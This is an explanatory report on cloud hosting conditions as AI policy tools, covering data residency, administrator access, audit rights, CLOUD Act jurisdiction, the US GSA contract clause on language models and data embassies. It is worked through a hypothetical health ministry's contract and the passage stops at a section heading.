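# Cloud hosting conditions as AI policy instruments: data location, administrator access and audit rights

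## How AI is hosted in the cloud and what a hosting condition is

A hosting condition is a requirement that a cloud company or its customer must meet before the company may store an AI model or run AI computing on its machines. Governments write these conditions into statutes, licences and procurement rules, and customers write them into contracts. Most specify where data and models may be stored, or who may administer, rent or inspect the machines.

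Suppose a health ministry signs a four-year, €40 million contract with a foreign cloud provider to run a language model on the records of 2 million patients. The ministry wants the records to stay in the country and wants no engineer abroad to read them. It also wants to find out if the provider fails to meet either requirement, which is the hardest of the three to achieve.

### The layers of a hosted AI service

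*Cloud Computing and International Security* (Mantellassi and Persi Paoli, 2024) describes cloud computing as on-demand access, over the internet, to a shared pool of computing resources that a third party manages. It saves money because many customers share the same hardware. Virtualisation makes this possible by letting one physical machine behave as several, while software keeps customers' data apart. A customer may rent bare virtual machines and storage (infrastructure as a service), an environment for building applications (platform as a service) or a finished application (software as a service). Customers can control and see less of the underlying hardware and software with each step from infrastructure to finished application.

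A hosted AI service has five layers. The first is the building, with its power, cooling and guards, and the second is the chips inside it. The third is the provider's management software, which assigns machines to customers, meters their use and gives administrators access. The fourth is the model, which consists of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can use them to run the model. The fifth is the customer's application, which is the only layer that a doctor in one of the ministry's hospitals opens.

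The provider is the company that operates the cloud service, and it may not own the chips or the building the service runs on. At Sines in Portugal, Start Campus builds and operates the site, and Nscale (2026) reports that it has installed more than 12,600 Nvidia chips there for Microsoft. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) lists Nscale as the owner of the chips and Microsoft as their user. A hospital that signs with Microsoft could therefore have its prompts answered on another company's chips in a third company's building. AI developers also mostly rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips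 and OpenAI as their user.

It is harder to tell from the outside who operates the model. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for ready-made models, Amazon's own team runs the accounts that hold the models, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states that the models' makers have no access to those accounts. Microsoft's equivalent, Foundry, has two arrangements. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and states that prompts are not available to OpenAI. For Claude, hosted on the same Azure cloud, "Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. (Inference means running a trained model on an input.) If the ministry chose Claude in Foundry, a contract that bound only Microsoft's administrators would leave out Anthropic's.

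### The path of a prompt

A doctor types a question about a patient. The ministry's application adds the relevant pages of the record, probably writes the whole request to its own log, and sends it encrypted to the provider. A machine at the edge of the provider's network must then decrypt it, and that machine may belong to a subcontractor. OpenAI, for example, uses Cloudflare, and requests to its US and European addresses are decrypted inside the chosen region. Filters check the text for harmful content, the model computes an answer, and the filters check the answer before it goes back to the doctor.

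The systems around the model may store a good deal of this exchange, even though the model itself stores none of it. OpenAI's published retention periods show which systems to check for stored data.

| Where a copy may remain | How long, under OpenAI's standard terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cache beside the chips, holding encrypted intermediate results | Up to 24 hours |
| Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires or to protect the service or others |
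| Conversation history | At least 30 days by default in one common interface; until the customer deletes it in others |
| Uploaded files | Until someone deletes them or a set expiry date passes |
| Search indexes built from uploaded files | Until 30 days after the customer deletes them |
| Outside tools that the model calls | Whatever the outside company's policy allows |

Customers can apply for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the abuse logs and stops some history from being stored. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models on written notice, and it keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child abuse material regardless of the customer's agreement.

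Sometimes the model's maker sets a hosting condition and the cloud provider enforces it. AWS's *Data retention* explains that a customer who wants Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and must permit human review by AWS, because the model's maker requires it. Under the same account setting, AWS keeps no copy with Claude Opus 4.8. If the ministry sets its account to zero retention and calls one of the Fable models, AWS blocks the request unless the ministry has obtained an exemption for that model. AWS's pages differ slightly on how much its staff may read. One allows review of any request to these models, while AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the version for its European Sovereign Cloud, limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. The ministry would want the narrower wording in its contract.

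If a Bedrock customer lets AWS send requests to other regions, AWS stores the retained copy in whichever region handled the request, so a setting chosen for capacity determines where patient data is stored for a month. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged prompts to Claude in Foundry can, in exceptional cases, leave Azure for review by Anthropic's safety staff.

### Location, administrator access and audit

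Three kinds of hosting condition follow from this. A location condition specifies where data or models must stay, and a carefully written one also specifies where they must be processed. For the ministry, it would cover the records, the prompts and answers, and every log that contains them. An access condition limits privileged access, the administrator rights that let a person or program change systems or reach customers' data. The ministry might require that only people it has approved may use such rights on its machines. An audit condition gives someone an audit right, a legal or contractual power to inspect the provider's records, systems or premises. Some governments also require customer screening, in which providers check who is renting their machines, chiefly to enforce export controls.

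A data location condition does not restrict who can read the data, though buyers often ask for one and assume that it does. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a technical framework for distributed AI inference, separates the questions of where processing occurs, who controls the systems, and what an adversary could learn. An institution can keep all its data in its home country and still expose readable text to a cloud administrator, a diagnostic log, an outside model company, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several. Audit rights do not protect any record by themselves, but they let the ministry learn whether the location and access conditions hold.

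### Residency, localisation and jurisdiction

Data residency is one of three similar-sounding terms that have different legal effects. It means keeping data, and where stated processing it, in a named place, and it is usually a product the customer buys. If an OpenAI customer selects Europe, OpenAI stores data and runs inference there. If the customer selects Australia or Japan, OpenAI only stores data there and may process the content elsewhere. None of these choices covers what OpenAI calls system data, such as account details, usage statistics and support requests.

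A data localisation law makes data residency compulsory. If parliament passed a law requiring patient records to stay in the country, the ministry could no longer agree to store them abroad in return for a lower price.

Jurisdiction is the power of a state's laws and courts over a provider, and it can extend to data held in another country. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after it had trouble obtaining data that American providers stored abroad. If the ministry's provider is American, a US order could reach records stored in the ministry's own capital. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) notes that Canada's government warns its departments of this general risk. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, designed its SecNumCloud qualification partly to protect sensitive data from such foreign laws.

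Two states may claim jurisdiction over the same machine, one because the building stands on its territory and the other because the operator is its national. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, cautions that a claim of jurisdiction does not amount to control. Whether a government can obtain data or stop a computation depends on its enforcement power, international agreements and the company's cooperation.

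### Why policymakers act through providers

A government can try to influence AI through developers, users, chip makers or cloud providers. The case for using cloud providers rests on the properties of computing power, or "compute". Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) name four in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*: large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity; suppliers can deny users access to chips, which is much harder to do with data or algorithms; compute can be quantified; and few companies make up its supply chain.

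Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the wider market for cloud infrastructure, AWS, Microsoft and Google received 67% of business spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

A provider can estimate how much computation a customer has used by multiplying the number of chips rented by their peak speed, the rental time and an assumed rate of use. It can do this from its billing records, without reading anything the customer has stored. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed, carry out about 10^24 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs at a threshold of 10^26 operations, 100 times as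 many.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, turned these observations into a proposal that much later work takes as its starting point. Airlines already check passengers' identities and refuse boarding on the state's behalf, and banks do something similar against money laundering. Compute providers, they argue, could fill four such roles:

- As **securers**, providers protect models and data against theft and attack. The paper judges ordinary protection good enough against opportunists but not against well-resourced, persistent experts.
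- As **record keepers**, they retain information on who used how much compute. They largely do so already, for billing.
- As **verifiers**, they actively check customers' identities and claims. They can probably tell a large training run from large-scale inference, but they could not, in 2024, confirm which data went into a model without looking at the customer's code and data.
- As **enforcers**, they cut off or limit a customer who breaks the rules. Closing an account is easy. Blocking one particular model was not yet possible without the same intrusion.

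Critics have since questioned how much this scheme can cover more than the reasoning behind it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable, and cites an objection that customer screening conflicts with privacy rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the providers' duties from training to inference, since the same companies supply both, but concludes that such governance is necessary but insufficient. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model and run it outside the big cloud providers.

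The ministry's purchase fits the original proposal poorly. Heim and colleagues had in mind the few firms that train or deploy the most powerful systems. They set aside services that sell access to a ready-made model, though they allowed that the four roles might help there too. More importantly, their scheme has the provider watch the customer for the state, whereas here the customer is part of the state and needs to watch the provider.

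### Who holds the evidence

This reversal exposes the central difficulty of hosting conditions, which is that the party bound by a condition usually holds the evidence of whether it complies. For example, a Microsoft customer with permission to switch off the storage of prompts for abuse monitoring can "verify" the change by checking that the Azure portal shows ContentLogging as "false". Microsoft's system generates that value. The ministry can learn from it how Microsoft has configured one feature, but can't rule out that another tool wrote a copy to another disk. Even if nobody is lying, the portal could still show "false" after an engineer's mistake.

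The ministry has some evidence of its own. It knows which regional address it sends requests to and can log everything it sends, and an inspector can confirm that the building is at the location given in the contract. But an inspection of the building can't show whether a copy has left it, and the provider holds the administrator logs, network records and disks that would help to show this. Some newer hardware offers remote attestation, in which the device signs a statement identifying itself and the software it is running. This requires less trust in the provider.

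Heim and colleagues recognised that providers would also need supervision, especially when provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, as with Google's own models or Amazon's ties to Anthropic. Both sides then profit from fast progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude in false reports. The paper proposes spot checks, licences for providers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which require a regulator with authority over the company. The ministry may have little power over a foreign provider beyond what it secures in the contract before signing.

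## Choosing the aim and the legal instrument

Before it signs a contract, the ministry needs to decide what harm it is trying to prevent, because that determines whether a given condition would help. Copying a condition from somebody else's contract is easier, and the ministry would very likely copy the one that keeps data in the country. More than 100 countries have some form of data localisation rule, according to *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, an overview by the law firm A&O Shearman.

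### From a harm to a condition

The ministry is hypothetical, but its circumstances are common. Its doctors will use the model to summarise patients' records and draft letters based on them. The provider has a data centre in the ministry's country, but its parent company and some of its administrators and support staff are abroad. The price is €10 million a year, or €5 per patient.

A useful way to begin is to list the steps that lead to the harm and look for one that a condition could block. Suppose a court in the parent company's country orders it to hand over one patient's record, which is hosted in another country. The parent passes the order to an administrator in either country, who uses privileged access to open the record, copies it and sends the copy to the court. A contract term requiring records to stay in the hosting country blocks none of these steps. It puts the provider in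 breach afterwards, and a company that must choose between breaking a contract and defying a court at home will probably break the contract.

The ministry could also block a step by choosing an operator over which the foreign court has no power, or by requiring machines whose administrators cannot read the records. Encryption under keys that only the ministry holds protects stored records, but the text must be readable while the model computes an answer, and an administrator with enough access could copy it then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the hardware keep data encrypted in memory and inaccessible to the machine's administrator.

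The same exercise with other harms fills in the rest of the ministry's list. The provider's government might forbid it to serve the ministry's country, or the provider might withdraw the model, and hospitals that had come to rely on it would lose it overnight. Or a subcontractor might write prompts to a log abroad by mistake, and nobody would tell the ministry. It therefore has three aims:

1. No foreign state reads the records, and nobody at the provider reads them without the ministry's approval.
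2. Hospitals keep a working service if the provider, or the provider's government, stops the original one.
3. The ministry and the national health-data regulator can see which model is running, on whose machines, and who has had access to the records.

Keeping the records in the country is worth asking for even though it is not on the list, because local inspectors can then enter the building that holds them and local courts can seize property there.

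### Five aims and the conditions that serve them

Governments and model makers have other aims that matter less to a hospital. A government may want to stop a rival country from renting computing power, and a model's maker will want to prevent theft of its weights. For each aim, one condition addresses the harm and a popular alternative does not.

| Aim | Condition that addresses it | Popular condition that does not |
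|---|---|---|
| Keep a foreign state from reading data | An operator outside that state's jurisdiction, or machines whose administrators cannot read the data | Data residency |
| Keep a rival from renting computing | Customer screening that covers owners and remote users | A ban on shipping chips to the rival's territory |
| Prevent theft of model weights | Limits on privileged access and on how much data can leave the machines | Hosting only in a friendly country |
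| Keep a service from being cut off | A tested replacement that the customer can start without the provider | A provider's promise to fight a cut-off order |
| Let a regulator see what runs | Usage records, plus an audit right that names the regulator | An assurance report |

The gap between location and jurisdiction can also benefit a customer. A&O Shearman notes that Luxembourg and Saudi Arabia have offered to host "data embassies", cloud facilities on their soil that fall under another state's law, so data can be stored abroad and remain under home law. The US Justice Department's Data Security Program, announced at the end of 2024, regulates who receives data. With some exceptions, it prohibits transfers of bulk sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", which include China and Russia.

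A ban on shipping chips has a similar weakness, because a company in the banned country can rent the same chips in a third country and use them remotely. Remote access, the subject of a US rule of November 2026, needs its own condition. Customer screening is the obvious candidate, and it works best on customers who train large models, since they are few, identifiable and committed to long jobs. Inference is harder to screen. As Samar Ansari points out in *Beyond Training*, it reaches the provider as a mass of small requests, many generated by software. A rival could spread its use over hundreds of accounts in different names, so screening that checks only account names will miss it.

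A thief could copy a model's weights in minutes. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in a little over five minutes. Hosting the model in a friendly country would not slow the transfer. Capping the outgoing traffic of the machines that hold the weights at 10 megabits per second would stretch it to nearly four days, and somebody might notice in that time. The cap need not hamper the service, because 10 megabits per second is enough to send more than a million characters of text every second. Screening customers does little to prevent this kind of theft, since the thief may be an employee or an intruder.

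Providers have tried to reassure customers who fear a cut-off. A&O Shearman reports that Microsoft has committed to challenging in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and has appointed only European nationals to its European board. The promise to go to court is useful, but hospitals would be without the service during the case unless a judge suspended the order immediately. A replacement service protects them better, provided the ministry has its data in a format another system can read and has rehearsed the switch.

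An assurance report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on a provider's controls, will not normally show a regulator which model answered a doctor on a particular day. To find that out, the regulator needs usage records and the power to compare them with the systems. How much it can learn depends on the service. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on capability gains that come from outside the base model, considers how providers might look for dangerous misuse. Where the provider serves a ready-made model, software could scan the traffic and keep logs only when a highly precise classifier flags a particular misuse. Where customers rent bare machines and run their own model, the same check might require advances in confidential computing. Providers could also watch for surges in computation, though *Position* cautions that misuse might not always stand out.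 It presents combined signals as more promising. A classifier's flag together with a surge might justify opening specific logs, unless a verified customer's ordinary business explains both.

This kind of oversight conflicts with the ministry's need to keep patient text secret, because each log a regulator can read is another place the text can leak from. The ministry can ease the conflict by having the provider record the model version, the machine, the time and the name of any administrator involved, but not the text itself.

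### The legal instruments compared

A condition has force only through a legal instrument, and the instruments differ most in whom they can bind. The table shows typical arrangements, mainly from US and European practice, but individual laws and contracts vary a good deal.

| Instrument | Who imposes it | Whom it binds | Who may inspect | What sanction follows | Does it reach subcontractors and foreign parents? |
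|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The exporting country's government | The exporter, and buyers who accept its terms | Export officials, usually with the host government's consent | Loss of the licence, fines, prosecution, a ban on further supply | Largely: controls follow the goods to later holders, and US chip rules also consider where a buyer's parent has its headquarters |
| Public procurement contract | The public body that buys | The main contractor | The buyer, as far as the contract provides | Suspension, termination, damages, exclusion from later tenders | Subcontractors if the contractor passes the terms on; parents if they sign |
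| Financial-sector law | Legislature and financial supervisors | Banks and insurers; in the EU, also cloud providers that supervisors designate as critical | The financial firm and its supervisors | Orders and fines | Subcontractors through compulsory contract terms; parents mostly indirectly |
| Data protection law | Legislature | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and companies that process it for them | The data protection authority; the customer, by contract | Orders to stop processing, fines, compensation | Subcontractors, yes; foreign companies in some cases, but it cannot cancel a foreign court's order |
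| National-security agreement | A government, often as the price of approving an investment | The companies that sign | Government agencies and outside monitors | Fines, or a forced sale | The foreign parent often signs; subcontractors as the agreement provides |
| Certification scheme | A public agency or standards body | Providers that apply | Approved auditors | Loss of the certificate | Subcontractors within the certified service; a few schemes, such as France's SecNumCloud, limit foreign ownership |
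| Private contract | The parties | The parties | Whoever has an audit right | Damages, termination | Only those who sign, or to whom the provider passes the terms on |

The table omits a general licence to operate a cloud because few governments issue one. Cullen International (2026) compared 14 jurisdictions and found that, planning and environmental permits aside, only China and Thailand require data centres or cloud providers to hold a national licence. They are also the only two that cap foreign ownership of data centres at a fixed figure. Most of the others review foreign investments case by case. Elsewhere, a government that wants to bind a foreign-owned provider therefore has to pass a specific law, bargain when the provider seeks approval for an investment, or use its power as a customer.

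An instrument can also serve a different aim from the one people associate with it. Export licences can be used to deny a rival computing power, but the Trump administration granted Nvidia and AMD licences to sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the sales, according to A&O Shearman. Anyone judging a licensing system should therefore read its conditions before assuming their purpose.

The ministry will rely mainly on its procurement contract, backed by data protection law. It can require a certificate from bidders, and if it is in the EU, the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would oblige it to assess sovereignty risks first. It should look closely at the provider's standard terms, because A&O Shearman warns that providers can often amend their master services agreements unilaterally. The firm also describes contracts that now include tables assigning each regulatory duty to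 one party or both. Some duties stay with the operator regardless of the contract. Under the EU's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity, for example, a data centre operator cannot pass its resilience and reporting obligations to its tenants.

None of this gives the ministry power over the foreign parent. The ministry can ask the parent to sign a guarantee, which would give it a richer company to sue, but the parent would still have to obey its home courts. The ministry's protection against a foreign court order has to come from its choice of operator and from technical limits on what administrators can read.

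### The US federal clause on language models

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has put many of these conditions into one standard contract clause, effective from 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that takes effect before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert published that month by the law firm Wiley. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

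GSA, a public buyer, worked out its aim while drafting its rules. In March 2026 it proposed a flat ban on AI components that non-US entities had made or controlled. By June it had replaced the ban with criteria (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Contractors were to use, as much as they could, models whose operator was incorporated in the United States and from which no foreign government could compel disclosure. Separate terms required contractors to keep government data on agreed premises or authorised services. They also required "eyes off" handling, in which software processes the data without human review and logs track the processing without recording the content. The June draft thus treated jurisdiction, location and access as distinct problems, as the ministry should.

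The October clause still contains requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. GSA relaxed the access terms somewhat by allowing cloud hosts, support firms and maintenance firms to reach government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. That wording leaves the provider's engineers to decide what is necessary while they are dealing with a fault. The ministry would do better to name the tasks that justify access and require its approval for each one.

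GSA also changed which subcontractors have duties under the clause. The June draft listed separate duties for a model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Nvidia objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final version gives duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. It covers a company that hosts the model and processes prompts, but not one that only supplied the chips. This is the right scope for a buyer worried about who can read its records.

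The weak point is verification. Contractors demonstrate compliance by passing the terms on, collecting attestations from subcontractors and documenting their own checks, and they must report a material violation within 72 hours. But an attestation comes from the party that would be at fault, and a contractor can report only the violations it discovers. The government keeps the right to run automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and it may suspend use at any time. These tests show how the model answers questions, but they can't detect whether an administrator has read a prompt or a copy is stored in another country, so GSA still depends largely on the contractor's honesty on those points.

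Two other features of the clause are also worth copying. It takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service, including terms that a user accepts with a click, so the provider cannot override it by changing those terms unilaterally. It also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. For example, if the ministry's requests about one rare infection tripled in a week, the count alone could reveal an outbreak. OpenAI's data residency offering excludes usage statistics, so an ordinary location condition might not cover such a count. A provider might not accept both terms for €10 million a year, since the ministry lacks the US government's buying power.

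### When there is no provider to bind

Every instrument in the comparison depends on someone signing an agreement, submitting an application or obeying a rule. People who run a model with published weights on their own machines have no provider to do this. Under GSA's clause, contractors need not pass down the foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose code and training data are public along with the weights. The exemption does not cover models with published weights but unpublished code and data. GSA can therefore influence which model a contractor offers, but a foreign laboratory that put its weights online has no obligations to GSA because it has signed no agreement.

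In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules at the point of inference and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. The ratings assume a large commercial provider and hold only where the operator cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five, so the figure of fifteen could change. The gap for self-hosted models would remain, because mechanisms that work through a provider's platform stop working when there is no provider.

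Defenders of cloud-based policy can reply that large-scale use still needs large data centres, whoever holds the weights. A rough calculation shows that this is correct for a consumer service with a billion users. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, that it processes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. If each user makes ten requests a day of 5,500 tokens each, and each chip runs at 20% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the service needs about 450,000 chips.

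The ministry's own demand is far smaller. If each of its 2 million patients generated ten requests a year of the same length, the work would occupy two to three chips on average. The ministry would need about 25 chips to handle peaks ten times as high. These fit in four servers in one room, so the health service would not need a large data centre, even though this is large-scale use by most standards.

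Harmful use may need even less hardware. One eight-chip server of this kind could process about a billion tokens a day, enough for a small group with a single purpose. Goemans and colleagues add that extra computing at inference can narrow the gap between open-weight models and the best proprietary ones. They cite 2025 results in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, and a model with only 4 billion weights matched larger reasoning models. The need for more tokens helps the defenders' case because it raises the amount of hardware required, but even a factor of 2.5 only increases eight chips to twenty, which fit in a few servers.

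The reply is stronger for training, because developers still train the most capable models on very large clusters, where a government can attach conditions before anyone releases the weights. This leverage may also weaken. Ansari suggests that a capability that once took 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model uses more computation at inference, and a thousand rented chips can perform that many in a month. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

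A large data centre may also have no cloud provider, because a company or a state can build one for its own use. Other governments may well detect it from its power supply, but that gives them no contract to enforce and no right to enter. They can legislate for sites on their own territory, or attach terms to the chips before export.

The ministry could benefit from self-hosting. At an assumed €50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, four servers with 32 chips in total would cost €1.6 million, or 4% of the contract's value. The contract also covers staff, storage, security and support, and perhaps a better model than any with published weights, so the ministry may still prefer to rent. But it could keep an open-weight model on its own machines as a standby, which no foreign provider or government could switch off remotely.

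## Writing a data location condition

The ministry can keep a standby on its own machines, but it plans to rent the main service, so the contract must specify where the provider may store and process patients' records. A common wording, "patient data shall remain in the country", leaves the provider to decide what "patient data" and "remain" mean, and providers differ on both.

### What the clause has to name

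Suppose a doctor uploads a scanned referral letter and asks for a summary. The service stores the file and extracts its text, perhaps adding it to a search index so the model can find it later. Copies of the prompt and output may remain in caches and safety logs, and a backup system copies anything saved to permanent storage. If the summary is wrong, someone at the hospital may attach a screenshot to a support request. If the ministry later fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the ministry's own examples), the letter could end up in a training file and leave traces in the new weights.

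A clause about "records" might cover uploaded files but not the other data the service holds. The ministry should list prompts, outputs, uploaded files, fine-tuning data and the resulting weights, search indexes, caches, safety logs, backups and support records.

Search indexes can reveal patient data, although they look the least like it. Many hold embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, and a provider might argue that these are not a medical record. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a model that guesses the passage behind an embedding and then corrects its guess step by step. The model recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and it recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

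Support records are easy to overlook because providers often classify them as administrative. OpenAI's data residency option doesn't cover them, nor does it cover the schema of a structured output, which lists the fields the model has to fill in. A schema with fields for a clinic's name and a patient's HIV status would reveal what information the ministry was looking for, but wouldn't identify the patients.

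The clause also needs separate wording for storage and processing. Encryption can protect a stored file, but in ordinary inference it cannot protect the text while the model is processing it. A clause that covers only storage therefore omits the stage at which the text is most exposed.

### What the residency options cover

The table compares the options that the main companies documented during 2026. Its sources are OpenAI's terms for software developers, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Data residency*, and Google Cloud and Microsoft documentation.

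| Service | Where the customer can have content stored | Where the model runs | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers | Ten regions | In the chosen region only for the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates | System data; outside tools; some caching in the other seven regions |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The same ten regions | In the chosen region for the same three | Text extraction from files, routing, logs without content |
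| Anthropic's own API | The US | The US, or anywhere | No option to keep data in any other country |
| Google Cloud's AI platform | The location the customer picks | Depends on the address that receives the request | Global addresses carry no guarantee; some European ones guarantee only the EU |
| Microsoft Foundry, for models that Microsoft hosts itself | The geography the customer picks | The same geography, any EU state, or anywhere, depending on the deployment type | Batch jobs can run anywhere; preview features may follow other rules |

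These gaps would affect the referral letter. For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises only that work on its AI chips stays in the region. Ordinary processors elsewhere may extract the text from a PDF or Word file, so the letter's full contents could leave Europe before a model in Europe summarised them. The gap is wider on the cheaper ChatGPT Business plan. Customers can choose a region outside the United States, but OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* says that safety and abuse-monitoring data stay in the United States.

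A European ministry that wanted to use Claude could not get European data residency from Anthropic directly. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists it as available through Amazon and Google, and in November 2026 still listed Microsoft's European option as "coming soon".

Choosing a cloud region in one country also does not guarantee that every prompt is processed there. Google Cloud has an address for its Paris region, but it processes prompts in France only for certain models and may process prompts for others elsewhere in the EU. Under Microsoft's Data Zone option, a prompt from one EU state may go to any other. Both arrangements might satisfy a ministry that only needs its data to stay under EU law, but neither keeps every prompt in the ministry's own country.

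A setting that keeps data in the right place on the day of signing may not keep it there, because providers change their services. Microsoft introduced "flex routing" in its Copilot assistant for Office, which lets the model run in the United States, Canada or Australia when European demand peaks. It is on by default for eligible European customers who joined after 25 March 2026, though an administrator can switch it off. Microsoft also excluded Anthropic's models from its EU Data Boundary, its general promise to keep European customers' data in Europe. It left those models off by default in the EU and the UK, but a separate setting for using them inside the Office applications is on by default for newer customers in those places. Microsoft's change log lists many services that have moved inside the boundary since 2023, but also several AI features added since 2024 that can send data outside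 it.

Some settings depend on the customer's programmers. With a general-purpose project key, a request to OpenAI's European address stays in Europe, but one to the standard address has no geographical limit. Omitting the address prefix in the ministry's code could therefore send a record outside Europe. The ministry can prevent this without relying on the provider by blocking the standard address at its firewall, but it can't check what happens after a request reaches the European address. Anthropic returns a field with each answer showing where the model ran. This would help to find mistakes, but Anthropic's own systems fill in the field.

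### Why location does not settle jurisdiction

Even if every copy stayed in the country, a foreign court might still be able to obtain one. The CLOUD Act, the American law of 2018, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft had refused to hand them over under an American warrant, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not extend to Ireland. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. Applied to the ministry, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

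1. An American investigator asks a judge for a warrant for the contents of an account. The judge must find probable cause to believe that they include evidence of a crime.
2. The investigator serves the warrant on the provider. American courts have power over companies based in the United States, and over some foreign companies that do enough business there.
3. The provider must produce the data if it has "possession, custody, or control" of it, wherever the disk is. A parent company that can obtain a file from its European subsidiary may well have control of that file.
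4. The provider can object. The Act gives it 14 days to do so if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and if disclosure might break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. The UK and Australia were the first two. For other countries, the provider can ask the court to weigh the conflict of laws, with no assurance of success.
5. A court may forbid the provider to tell the ministry about the warrant.

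The Act does not require a provider to decrypt data if it does not have the key. This helps protect stored records but does little to protect prompts.

If the ministry is in the EU, the provider could face one legal system that requires disclosure and another that forbids it. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data has no force in itself unless an international agreement supports it. The EU claims a similar reach for its own investigators. Since August 2026, its e-evidence regulation has let a prosecutor or judge in one member state order companies that serve the EU market to produce data regardless of where they store it.

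On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French permission. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the body that buys for French schools and town halls, as heise online's *Not sovereign* reported. Carniaux answered, "No, I cannot guarantee that," according to it-daily's *Legal Director confirmed*. He added that such a transfer had never happened. ActuIA reported Microsoft's position that it would provide the data if compelled.

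The testimony shows that the promise to store data in Europe cannot rule out American orders to disclose it. It doesn't show that such orders are common, but customers can't easily check Carniaux's statement that none had succeeded, because a court can order secrecy. Even a small chance of disclosure may matter to the ministry if the patient is a minister or a general.

A foreign state can also interrupt a service without reading any data. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft said that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court as an institution, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned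 official's disconnection.

In both versions, Khan lost access to the email account. They differ on how far Microsoft, rather than the court, was responsible, and Microsoft did not specify in its statement who disconnected the account. Either way, the mailbox's location was irrelevant, because sanctions bind the company that provides the service. If the United States sanctioned an official in the ministry, a clause keeping data in the country would not preserve that official's access.

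### Data embassies

Some states have tried the reverse arrangement, storing data abroad but keeping it under their own law. In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of important state registers in a Luxembourg data centre. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, much as with an embassy. If an invasion or a cyberattack disabled the data centres in Estonia, the state could keep working from the copies.

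Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a broader scheme in its draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025. A foreign government could have a "private hub" for its own use, governed by its own law. For an "extended hub", the two governments would agree to let a company run the site and serve customers under the foreign state's law. In a "virtual hub", ordinary commercial customers' content in a Saudi data centre would be subject to the law and courts of a designated foreign state.

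A data embassy restrains only the host country. If an American company ran the machines, US authorities could still use a CLOUD Act warrant to demand data from it. The host country also keeps physical control of the power supply and the surrounding streets, so the guest country has to trust it to honor the treaty. A data embassy abroad could be a good site for the ministry's backups in a war.

### The EU's proposed assurance levels

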